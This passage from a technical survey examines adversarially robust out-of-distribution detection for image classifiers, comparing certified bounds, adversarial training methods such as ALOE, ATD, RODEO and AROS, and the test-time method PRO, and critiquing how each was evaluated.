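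Bayesian neural networks can also limit confidence on out-of-distribution inputs. The Gaussian method of Kristiadi and colleagues keeps two-class confidence below 1 but does not reduce it to 0.5. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) adds infinitely many ReLU features to address the remaining overconfidence. Neither method limits the effect of small perturbations to a given image.

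### How little of the input space a proof covers

A radius of 0.01 is about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale, less than a third of the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10. In Euclidean distance, the corners of the cube are 0.55 from its centre, while uniform noise is typically 16 or more from any photograph. The guarantees extend somewhat beyond the training radius but weaken. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 46.1% to 39.2% when the radius was increased to 8 steps. For GOOD100 on SVHN, doubling the radius to 0.06 lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 97.3% to 80.6%.

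The published guarantees cover only the neighbourhoods of the test images. A bound can be computed for any new image with about as much computation as running the network, but the bound is not guaranteed to be low. GOOD100's guaranteed AUROC on SVHN was at least 96.8% for every set of photographs tested but 73.5% for blurred noise, perhaps because the noise is about as smooth as the images of house numbers in SVHN.

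A method can also have a good guaranteed AUROC but a useless guarantee at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images passed, then calculated what share of out-of-distribution images might pass in the worst case. For ProoD, that share was 99.9% or 100% on every test set in their main comparison, because the proved upper limit on confidence was above the threshold for nearly every out-of-distribution image.

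Depth is the main obstacle to stronger guarantees. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds as central to all recent leading methods of certified training. It writes each interval as a centre and a radius $r$. A linear layer turns the radius into $|W|\,r$, and because $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights, errors can never cancel.

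Suppose one layer computes $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the next adds and subtracts those results to get $2a$ and $2b$. If $a$ and $b$ can each vary by 0.1, then $2a$ can vary by 0.2, but interval arithmetic gives 0.4. Five such pairs of layers make the interval 32 times too wide. Training against the bound avoids such weights but restricts what the network can compute. Larger discriminators, with up to eight layers, did not improve ProoD's guarantees.

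Methods based on linear relaxations usually give tighter bounds than intervals but are less general, according to *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make models secure. Until recently, both were largely limited to a few kinds of architecture.

Randomised smoothing evaluates the network on many noisy copies of the input, so it does not need to pass bounds through the layers. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) combines smoothing with a diffusion model that removes the noise, and obtains certificates for standard detectors. Smoothing can also stabilise detection scores without providing a certificate.

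Researchers have since applied certification to language models, though with a different goal. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove upper limits on the probability that a model built for a narrow task, such as customer support, produces text outside its domain, even when a user tries to make it do so. These limits apply to what the model writes and do not make the model less confident when it is wrong.

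## Stronger attacks on robust detectors, and better outliers

For CIFAR-10 photographs, proved limits on confidence are still weak at the usual perturbation radius of 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Claims of robustness at that radius therefore rest mostly on tests with attacks, and a weak attack can fail even when the detector isn't robust. Several detectors that looked robust in their own papers did much worse when other researchers used stronger attacks.

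### ALOE and ATOM

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced ALOE in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*. Like RATIO, ALOE perturbs both labelled pictures and outliers, but it limits how much each pixel value can change instead of the Euclidean distance from the original.

They also pointed out that an attacker can exploit either kind of mistake. Suppose a car has a detector that rejects unfamiliar objects before a classifier identifies traffic signs. An attacker could alter a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a stop sign, or alter a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it. Earlier work on robust detection had mostly considered the first attack.

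Chen and colleagues' attack uses PGD to pull the probabilities towards uniform for in-distribution pictures. For OOD pictures, it lowers the entropy of the probabilities, which makes the network confident in some class. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over six OOD test sets, with confidence as the score. The attack perturbed both kinds of picture, changing each pixel value by at most one step.

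| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6 | 10.3 | 71.9 | 2.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5 | 25.1 | 87.7 | 2.9 |
| Standard adversarial | 87.2 | 66.7 | 71.8 | 41.3 |
| Standard adversarial, plus unperturbed outliers | 97.8 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| ALOE | 98.3 | 91.3 | 83.7 | 61.2 |

Perturbing the outliers as well as the labelled pictures added 13 points under attack on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. ALOE's classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.1% from ordinary training.

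The radius was tiny, though. With a radius of 4 steps, ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 75.5%.

Chen and colleagues also tested adversarial examples aimed at the classifier instead of the detector. The detectors mostly accepted these pictures, although Hein and colleagues had suggested that they are a kind of out-of-distribution input. With a threshold that passes 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, ALOE rejected 8.9% of the adversarial ones. Chen and colleagues consider this correct, because a picture altered by one step still shows the same object.

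ATOM, a method from 2021, selects informative outliers instead of drawing them at random, as Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) explain in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. Its developers attacked only the OOD test images.

### Attacking the detection score at radius 8

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retested these methods and others with a radius of 8 steps in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* They used PGD to shift the score each detector uses to separate the two groups, lowering it for in-distribution pictures and raising it for OOD ones.

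Some earlier evaluations attacked only the classifier, which is a poor test of how easily an attacker can fool the detector. A perturbation that changes the label from "cat" to "dog" does not have to make the network less confident. One defence, OSAD, adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained network. Attacks on its classifier left its detection AUROC at 81.3%, close to the 82.7% it reached on clean images, but attacks of the same size on its detection score lowered AUROC to 54.4%.

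The retest used several scores besides confidence. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's internal features $z$ lie from those of the known classes. It fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ to the features of each class $k$, with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, and takes the distance to the nearest class:

$$\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

OpenMax is another score, which recalibrates the logits with a probability model fitted to each class. The next table shows AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD test sets. HAT is a variant of adversarial training that loses less accuracy, and ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method.

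| Method and score | Clean | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Standard adversarial training, confidence | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ALOE, confidence | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

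The detector that did best on clean images ranked 100% of attacked pairs in the wrong order, after rounding. When both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked, every method except ATD did worse than chance.

Attacking both sides is harsher because AUROC depends on the gap between two scores. Suppose a familiar picture scores 0.9, a foreign one scores 0.4, and an attack can move either score by 0.3. Attacking one side leaves 0.6 against 0.4, or 0.9 against 0.7, so the familiar picture still scores higher. Attacking both gives 0.6 against 0.7, and the foreign picture scores higher. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that this effectively doubles the attacker's budget, and they consider the one-sided tests more realistic. A real attacker usually wants either to get a foreign input accepted or to get a familiar one rejected. ALOE and HAT did somewhat better than chance in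 the one-sided tests, so the last column alone makes earlier defences look worse than they would be in most uses.

The results also depend on the attack radius. At a radius of 4 steps with both sides attacked, ATD reached 88.3% and HAT with OpenMax 63.3%, but ALOE with confidence reached only 37.3%. Chen and colleagues measured 75.5% for ALOE at the same radius, also with both sides attacked. Both groups used 10 attack iterations, so the difference probably comes mainly from the networks, the training radius and the choice of test pictures, and stronger attacks account for only part of ALOE's apparent collapse.

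The comparison is uneven in other ways. The vision transformer was not adversarially trained, and the other rows use convolutional networks. ATD and ATOM were tested with 100 attack steps and the rest with 10. If anything, this should favour the other baselines, though more steps made little difference for the two detectors that Azizmalayeri and colleagues checked. The comparison did not include RATIO.

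### A discriminator trained on perturbed pictures

ATD ("adversarially trained discriminator") leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate network to tell in-distribution features from OOD ones. It has three parts. A feature extractor $f$, taken from a classifier already trained with HAT, turns each image into features that change little under attack. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $v$ into artificial features. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that features came from an in-distribution image.

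The discriminator maximises the following expression, while the generator minimises it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\Bigl[\log \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} D(f(x+\delta))\Bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\Bigl[\log\bigl(1-\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} D(f(x+\delta))\bigr)\Bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[\log(1-D(G(v)))\bigr]$$

The first term trains the discriminator to accept familiar pictures even under the worst perturbation. The second trains it to reject real outliers (photographs of food) that have also been perturbed as adversarially as possible. The third trains it to reject the artificial features, which need no perturbation because the generator is already trained to produce features that the discriminator accepts. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

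Generating features is easier than generating whole images, and the generator should cover more kinds of OOD input than a single photo dataset does. But the robust extractor mattered most. When both in-distribution and OOD inputs were attacked, replacing it with an ordinary extractor cut ATD's AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9%. AUROC was 51.1% when the robust extractor was kept but the discriminator was trained without perturbations, and about 55% when the generator produced whole images and no extractor was used.

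Robustness to attacks on in-distribution inputs can conflict with robustness to attacks on outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues showed this by training a small network on points in a plane and drawing the boundary it learned. Perturbing only the in-distribution points during training pushed the boundary away from them. Perturbing only the outliers pulled the boundary in tightly around the in-distribution points, which made those points easier to attack. When both were perturbed, the boundary moved outwards only in directions where there were no outliers.

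A one-dimensional example adapted from Mirzaei and Mathis makes the limit precise. Suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 9, foreign inputs lie between 11 and 20, and an attacker can move any input by 1. Familiar inputs can then reach 10 from below and foreign ones from above, so only a threshold at 10 separates the two groups under attack. If the foreign inputs began at 10.5 instead, no threshold would work, because protecting every familiar input requires a threshold of at least 10 and protecting every foreign input requires one of at most 9.5.

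ATD's results on similar pictures fit this. Its 69.3% average includes 90.2% on handwritten digits and 93.7% on flowers, but only 47.0% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which the average leaves out, ATD reached 38.0% and HAT with OpenMax reached 36.8% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution pictures were attacked. ATD's large average advantage therefore almost disappears in this near-OOD test.

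ATD's discriminator is separate from the classifier, so these figures measure ranking, not the classifier's confidence. A system could use ATD to reject OOD images, but the classifier's confidence on any image that ATD accepts would not change.

### Close and varied outliers

The food photographs were a fixed collection, and work on outlier exposure had already shown how much the choice of outliers matters when there are no attacks. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) argue that this choice matters more under attack. They retrained ALOE and ATD with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise in place of Tiny ImageNet outliers. Both methods became notably worse at detecting CIFAR-100 pictures, especially under attack.

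Their case for close outliers starts from a simple model. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred on zero, the foreign test inputs follow one centred on $a$, and the training outliers follow one centred on $a'$, all with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best boundary that training can find lies halfway between zero and $a'$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of $\epsilon$ produces an average error of

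$$\tfrac12\Bigl[1-\Phi\bigl(\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\epsilon\bigr)\Bigr]+\tfrac12\Bigl[1-\Phi\bigl(\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta-\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\epsilon\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The first half counts familiar inputs that the detector rejects, and the second counts foreign inputs that it accepts.

Suppose the foreign inputs are centred at a distance of 4, in the same direction as the training outliers, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The error is 6.7% with training outliers at distance 4, 15.7% at distance 6, and 34.6% at distance 8, where the boundary has moved out to where the foreign inputs are. Without an attack, the errors would be 2.3%, 8.0% and 25.0%, so distant outliers are a problem even then, and the attack makes it worse.

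A detector needs training outliers that lie in many directions from the familiar inputs, as well as close to them. If all the outliers lie to the right of the familiar inputs, the boundary is a straight line on the right, and the detector accepts foreign inputs on the left. When the data has very little spread, the detector's worst-case error is 50%, because it classifies every familiar input correctly but misses every foreign one. Outliers spread evenly over a sphere around the familiar inputs produce a spherical boundary, and the worst-case error falls to zero. This holds only for foreign inputs at the distance assumed in the model.

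RODEO makes such outliers from the familiar pictures themselves:

1. It looks up words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw". A filter removes words that are too similar to the familiar classes.
2. It adds noise to a familiar picture, up to between 30% and 60% of the way to pure noise.
3. A diffusion model removes the noise, while CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, steers the result towards one of the new descriptions.
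4. It discards results that CLIP still matches to the original class.

Adversarial training then treats the generated pictures as one additional class, and the output for that class is the detection score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that such a class detects OOD inputs worse than a uniform target does, but they did not train against perturbations.

To isolate the effect of the outliers, Mirzaei and colleagues kept this training and changed only the source of the outliers. For the two datasets with ten classes, they treated one class at a time as familiar and the others as foreign. The results are AUROC in per cent with both familiar and foreign inputs attacked, except in the last column.

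| Source of the outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | Average of six datasets | Average, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.2 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet photographs | 69.3 | 42.8 | 1.3 | 36.5 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet blended with familiar pictures | 30.8 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 25.3 | 62.6 |
| Dream-OOD, another diffusion method | 24.7 | 51.4 | 1.2 | 22.7 | 62.4 |
| RODEO | 70.2 | 94.6 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 85.1 |

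On CIFAR-10, using plain ImageNet photographs as outliers worked almost as well as RODEO's more elaborate method. RODEO's advantage came from data that look nothing like ordinary photographs, such as digits and medical scans, where its outliers keep the style of the in-distribution images but change their content.

Mirzaei and colleagues also summarised closeness and variety in a single number. It fits their argument on average but not for CIFAR-10, where blending ImageNet with familiar pictures scored slightly higher than ImageNet alone (3.34 against 3.21) but gave less than half the AUROC under attack. A blended picture that still shows part of a cat is close to the data but misleading as an outlier. Their third condition, that outliers must be recognisably different in content, probably explains this result better than the number does.

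In the more usual test, where all CIFAR-10 classes are in-distribution and there are several OOD test sets, RODEO barely improved on ATD. When both in-distribution and OOD inputs were attacked, it reached 69.5%, compared with 69.1% for ATD. The gain was larger for CIFAR-100, from 54.8% to 64.7%.

### AROS: making perturbations die out

AROS, the method of Mirzaei and Mathis, needs no collected outlier images. Like ATD, it starts from an adversarially trained feature extractor. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples artificial outliers from the tails, keeping only samples less likely than 99.9% of the training features. These outliers closely surround the data.

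The main novelty is what happens to the features next. AROS treats them as the starting point $z(0)$ of a system that evolves over time:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

The function $h$ is a neural network, and the system runs until $t=5$. A point where $h(z)=0$ is an equilibrium, because the system stays there. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it from nearby starting points. For example, in one dimension, $h(z) = -2(z-3)$ has a stable equilibrium at 3. If an attack moves the starting point from 3 to 3.5, the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5 × $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00002, at $t=5$.

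In many dimensions, stability depends on the matrix of derivatives of $h$. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the equilibrium is stable. Computing eigenvalues at every training step would be slow, so AROS uses a condition that guarantees negative real parts. Every diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (0.5, −2) meets this condition, and its eigenvalues are about −3.4 and −1.6.

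The training loss therefore combines a classification term for familiar and artificial features with penalties for movement at the starting points and for violating the stability condition. One penalty is probably misprinted with the wrong sign, since it rewards positive diagonal entries, which should be negative according to the accompanying text. A final layer with orthogonal weights keeps the equilibria for familiar and artificial features apart.

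Mirzaei and Mathis tested AROS against earlier methods with 1,000 attack steps and 10 random starts, at radius 8 and with both sides attacked. In these near-OOD tests, AUROC was as follows, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, clean | Attacked | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| ALOE | 78.8 | 16.1 | 43.6 | 1.3 |
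| ATD | 82.0 | 37.1 | 57.5 | 12.1 |
| RODEO | 75.6 | 37.8 | 61.5 | 29.0 |
| AROS | 88.2 | 80.1 | 74.3 | 67.0 |

ATD's score fell from 69.3% in its own paper to 37.1% almost entirely because the first figure is an average that includes datasets of digits and flowers, while the second is for one difficult dataset. The longer attack had little effect, since Azizmalayeri and colleagues had already measured 38.0% for this pair of datasets with a tenth of the steps.

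The comparison probably contains at least one copying error. For two other OOD test sets, LSUN and iSUN, each method's published results for ALOE and ATD are the same whether the familiar data are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues had found much lower values for the CIFAR-100 version of ATD. AROS's lead is smaller on some far-OOD pictures, and it trails RODEO when a CIFAR-10 model is tested on LSUN, with 82.4% under attack compared with RODEO's 85.1%.

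The ablations suggest that the artificial outliers contribute less than the stability condition. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, replacing the whole stability loss with an ordinary classification loss cut AUROC under attack from 80.1% to 17.6%. Replacing the carefully placed outliers with random Gaussian noise in feature space cut it only to 76.5%, and adding real food photographs raised it to 81.6%. The noise result differs sharply from RODEO's, but RODEO used noise images rather than noise in the feature space of a robust extractor.

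The stability theorem proves that states within some neighbourhood of a stable equilibrium return to it. It does not establish how large that neighbourhood is, or whether features perturbed by a pixel attack stay inside it. The theorem therefore does not certify AROS, and the evidence for AROS's robustness is empirical, as it is for ATD.

### Smoothing the training problem

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) addresses a different problem with adversarial training. It makes the loss change abruptly as the weights change, so training converges poorly and produces worse features for detection. The paper's method, SaGD, uses sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, much as an attack changes the pixels, then takes the gradient there and applies it to the original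 weights. This favours weights for which the loss stays low under small changes.

SaGD places features in two curved spaces at once, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, and draws the features of each class together. It does not rely on a large outlier collection. Compared with ATD, it reduced the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate by 14.9% for CIFAR-10 and 17.7% for CIFAR-100, and raised AUROC by 7.5% and 10.2%, respectively.

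These gains are averages over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. An average can hide a serious weakness. A detector with an AUROC of 95% on clean pictures, 90% under four attacks and 20% under the fifth would average 79%, but an attacker would use the fifth. The average is useful for judging how well a detector performs across a range of conditions, but it is not comparable with the worst-case results for ATD and AROS.

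### When extreme confidence hides the gradient

All these results depend on attacks that follow a gradient, and an overconfident network can hide it. Take a detector whose score is $s = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the difference between its two logits. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x s = s\,(1-s)\,\nabla_x g$$

The factor $s(1-s)$ falls from 0.105 at $g = 2$ to about $10^{-52}$ at $g = 120$. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use can't represent a value that small, so it rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays at its random starting point, so the detector appears to withstand any number of attack steps.

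Miscalibration alone can put a detector in this state. For example, multiplying both logits by 60 turns a difference of 2 into 120. The probabilities become far too extreme and the attack fails, even though the detector makes the same decisions and is no more robust.

Temperature scaling undoes this. Dividing the logits by 60 restores the factor of 0.105, so PGD can again follow $\nabla_x g$. For a two-output detector, the division preserves how inputs rank by logit difference, so any perturbation that reverses a ranking in the scaled version also reverses it in the original. If AUROC under attack falls after scaling, the earlier figure overstated the detector's robustness because the attack was too weak. The attacker can scale the logits on a private copy, so leaving the deployed system unscaled doesn't prevent the attack.

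How much vanishing gradients weaken an attack depends on its loss. Chen and colleagues' attack on in-distribution images uses the cross-entropy with a uniform target, whose gradient for each logit is $p_k - 1/K$. With ten classes, this is 0.9 for the top class even at full confidence, so saturation does not stop the attack. Their attack on out-of-distribution images lowers the entropy, whose gradient is zero when the prediction is exactly uniform. Temperature scaling does not help, because equal logits remain equal after division. An attacker would have to raise the logit of one class at a time, and even this fails if the logits are flat around the image, as they often are after training on outliers.

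Li and colleagues train with an attack called Jitter, which includes a form of temperature scaling. Jitter divides the logits by their largest absolute value and multiplies them by 10 before applying softmax, which in effect sets a separate temperature for each picture. For example, logits of 120 and 0 become 10 and 0, so the smaller probability is about 0.00005, which is easily large enough to compute with.

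Perturbations computed on other networks can also test for a hidden gradient, since they do not use the detector's own. If the gradient were hidden, these transferred perturbations should do more damage than direct attacks. They did less damage to ATD. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, its AUROC never fell below 86.5% under transferred perturbations, compared with 69.3% under direct attack. AutoAttack, which does not rely on gradients alone, lowered it only slightly further, to 68.8%.

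AROS passes similar checks. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at a radius of 16, its AUROC was between 82.3% and 84.7% under three transfer attacks, but fell to 70.3% under the direct attack. At a radius of 8, it fell to 78.9% under AutoAttack and 76.4% under an adaptive version.

One of its ablations is harder to explain. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the robust feature extractor with an ordinary one, AROS still had an AUROC of 56.7% under attack, whereas the same change left ATD with 2.9% in its own tests. An attack can usually move an ordinary network's features a long way, and a stable system downstream can only correct small displacements. The stable system also shrinks the gradient during backpropagation, by a factor of $e^{-10}$ in the one-dimensional example. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the shrinkage doesn't weaken the attack until rounding sets in, but Mirzaei and Mathis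 aimed their attack at the final probability, where saturation shrinks the gradient further. Attacking the logits instead, or pushing an OOD picture's features directly towards those of a familiar one, would better test whether the remaining robustness is real.

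## Searching for the worst score at test time

Adversarial training searches for harmful perturbations during training, but the same kind of search can also run at test time, on each input the network receives. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method, PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. PRO perturbs each input to lower the network's confidence, then uses the lowest confidence found as the input's score. The method relies on confidence falling more for out-of-distribution inputs than for in-distribution ones.

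### How PRO scores an input

Let $g(x)$ be any detection score that should be high for familiar inputs, such as confidence. PRO replaces it with the lowest score nearby:

$$g^*(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

It approximates this minimum as follows:

1. Record the score of the unaltered picture.
2. Take one small gradient step, as in PGD, in the direction that lowers the score.
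3. Record the score of the new picture.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to seven times, and return the lowest score recorded.

Here is an invented example with two pictures and three steps:

| Picture | Confidence at the start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | PRO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Foreign | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

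Plain confidence ranks the foreign picture higher, and PRO reverses the order. PRO keeps the minimum score instead of the last one because a step can overshoot, as the third step does on the foreign picture. Chen, Yeh and colleagues found that large steps raised many foreign scores this way, even though the steps followed the gradient downwards.

The steps are normally tiny. One of the CIFAR-10 settings they list is five steps of 0.001 on normalised pixel values, which moves a pixel by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. Over such a short distance $r$, the score falls roughly in proportion to its slope:

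$$g^*(x) \approx g(x) - r\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert_1$$

PRO mostly adds information about how steeply the score changes around the input. This helps only if foreign inputs have steeper slopes than familiar inputs with the same confidence. Suppose a two-class network has margins of 2.75 on a foreign picture and 2.44 on a familiar one, and the search lowers both by 1. The confidences fall from 0.94 and 0.92 to 0.85 and 0.81, so the foreign picture still ranks higher.

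### The argument for adversarially trained models

Chen, Yeh and colleagues argue that PRO should work best on adversarially trained networks. Such training keeps confidence high around familiar inputs, while nothing in it keeps confidence high around foreign ones. They support the first half with a short proof. Suppose the worst-case cross-entropy loss on familiar inputs averages less than $\mathcal{E}$. This loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class, so a low loss means that $p_y$ stays high under attack. By Jensen's inequality,

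$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\, \max_k p_k(x+\delta)\Bigr] > e^{-\mathcal{E}}$$

If $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.5, for example, the lowest confidence near a familiar input is above 0.61 on average.

The proof assumes that the most probable class is the true one, but the bound also holds when the network is wrong, because the largest probability is never smaller than the true class's probability.

A more serious limitation is that the bound applies to the average confidence. Suppose the lowest confidence is 0.99 for 80% of familiar inputs and 0.1 for the other 20%. The average loss is then 0.47, and the bound correctly puts the average confidence above 0.62. But a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would have to be 0.1, which is the lowest confidence possible with ten classes, so it would reject nothing.

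The bound is also weak for real networks. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54.2% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Each mistake has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, because the true class has a probability of at most one half. The average loss is therefore at least 0.38, so the highest confidence the bound can guarantee is 0.69. PRO's perturbations are far smaller than those attacks, so familiar inputs should lose much less confidence under PRO, but this may also be true of ordinary networks.

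The proof doesn't cover out-of-distribution inputs, although PRO depends on their scores falling further than those of in-distribution inputs. In experiments by Augustin and colleagues, standard adversarial training also made confidence on out-of-distribution images harder to raise, so it may reduce the gradients that PRO uses. Chen, Yeh and colleagues support the claim about out-of-distribution inputs with measurements rather than a proof. One-step perturbations shifted confidence more on out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones, for both their "robust" CIFAR-10 network and an ordinary one.

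### Results on CIFAR-10

They tested PRO with four scores, including plain confidence and generalised entropy (GEN). GEN is a sum over the $M$ most probable classes, with a minus sign so that high values mean familiar:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{\gamma}(1-p_j)^{\gamma}$$

The next table gives FPR95 (lower is better) and AUROC, in per cent, averaged over six OOD test sets. KNN scores an input by its distance to the nearest training examples in the network's feature space. ODIN, an older method, perturbs inputs in the opposite direction, to raise the network's confidence.

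| Score | Default model, FPR95 | Default model, AUROC | "Robust" model, FPR95 | "Robust" model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 37.21 | 89.83 | 32.85 | 91.63 |
| PRO with confidence | 31.38 | 90.06 | 26.36 | 91.62 |
| GEN | 41.04 | 90.30 | 42.85 | 92.14 |
| PRO with GEN | 29.60 | 91.79 | 19.82 | 95.00 |
| KNN | 27.52 | 92.19 | 30.04 | 93.27 |
| ODIN | 63.81 | 86.26 | 68.73 | 78.77 |

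PRO with GEN is the best method on the robust model by a wide margin, but KNN beats it on the default model. With plain confidence as the score, PRO lowers FPR95 by about 6 points on both models and leaves AUROC almost unchanged. It therefore improves detection at the threshold FPR95 uses, but not the overall ranking.

The gains are largest on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, switching from plain confidence to PRO and GEN lowers FPR95 from 53.1% to 37.4% on the default model and from 44.9% to 29.6% on the robust one. On handwritten digits, adding PRO to plain confidence worsens detection on both models.

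PRO needs no retraining, but its step size and number of steps need tuning. Chen, Yeh and colleagues tune them on the validation set of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Krumpl and colleagues describe this set as containing both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

### What makes the "robust" model robust

Chen, Yeh and colleagues describe the second model as adversarially trained, but the source they cite for it describes a way of compressing networks. They label the model LRR, for learning rate rewinding, a method that trains a network, removes some of its weights, restarts the learning-rate schedule and trains again, repeating this several times. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) used it to make small networks that withstand image corruptions such as noise and blur.

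The best single LRR network in Diffenderfer and colleagues' paper, presumably the one on RobustBench, has 96% of its weights removed. They trained it with AugMix, which blends randomly altered versions of a picture with the original, and it was 91.24% accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. Their method doesn't search for a worst-case perturbation, and they contrast it with a rival's "computationally expensive adversarial training procedure".

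The comparison therefore doesn't test the argument about a bounded adversarial loss. The two models also differ in architecture and data augmentation, and the figures for the robust model come from a single network, while those for the default model are averages over three. Any of these differences could explain part of the improvement.

PRO was much less helpful for the other three CIFAR-10 models that Chen, Yeh and colleagues call robust. Two are ensembles of compressed networks trained with AugMix or added noise, and the third is a single network trained with AugMix.

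| Model | FPR95, plain confidence | FPR95, best PRO variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of LRR networks | 21.41 | 23.09 |
| Ensemble of networks with binary weights | 25.15 | 27.21 |
| AugMix network | 25.19 | 23.92 |

Plain confidence on the LRR ensemble came within 2 points of PRO's best result on the single LRR network, without any search.

### PGD-trained models, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Chen, Yeh and colleagues name no models trained with PGD, so their claim about adversarial training remains untested. The closest evidence is from Krumpl and colleagues, whose PGD-trained ImageNet networks became worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the perturbation radius grew. They tested 21 detectors, including ODIN but not PRO. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone, so an average over other detectors is a poor guide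 to how PRO would perform on these networks.

On CIFAR-100, adding the search to GEN lowered average FPR95 only slightly, from 56.0% to 55.7% on the default model and from 52.7% to 52.2% on the LRR model.

The ImageNet results are similar. On the default network, PRO raised the near-OOD AUROC of plain confidence from 76.0% to 76.9%. On far-OOD pictures, it worsened the FPR95 of confidence from 51.5% to 52.9% and of GEN from 35.6% to 37.2%. A network trained with PixMix, another augmentation method, gained more. With entropy as the score, its near-OOD FPR95 fell from 64.7% to 61.7%. Two other networks chosen for their robustness started with worse softmax scores, especially on near-OOD pictures.

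Chen, Yeh and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the number of classes. In networks with more classes, the same small perturbation shifted confidence on familiar pictures more, which reduces the difference that PRO depends on.

### Is stability a separate signal?

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied whether a prediction's stability provides information that its confidence doesn't. They applied six mild changes to each picture, including rotation, blur and random noise, and measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed.

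They proved that a change can flip the label only if the margin between the top two logits is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. Small margins thus make flips more likely, and the margin can already be read from the unaltered output. Stability can add information beyond the margin only if the logits move by different amounts for pictures with similar margins. Among familiar pictures with similar margins, the size of the movement barely distinguished correct from wrong predictions, with an AUROC of 0.515.

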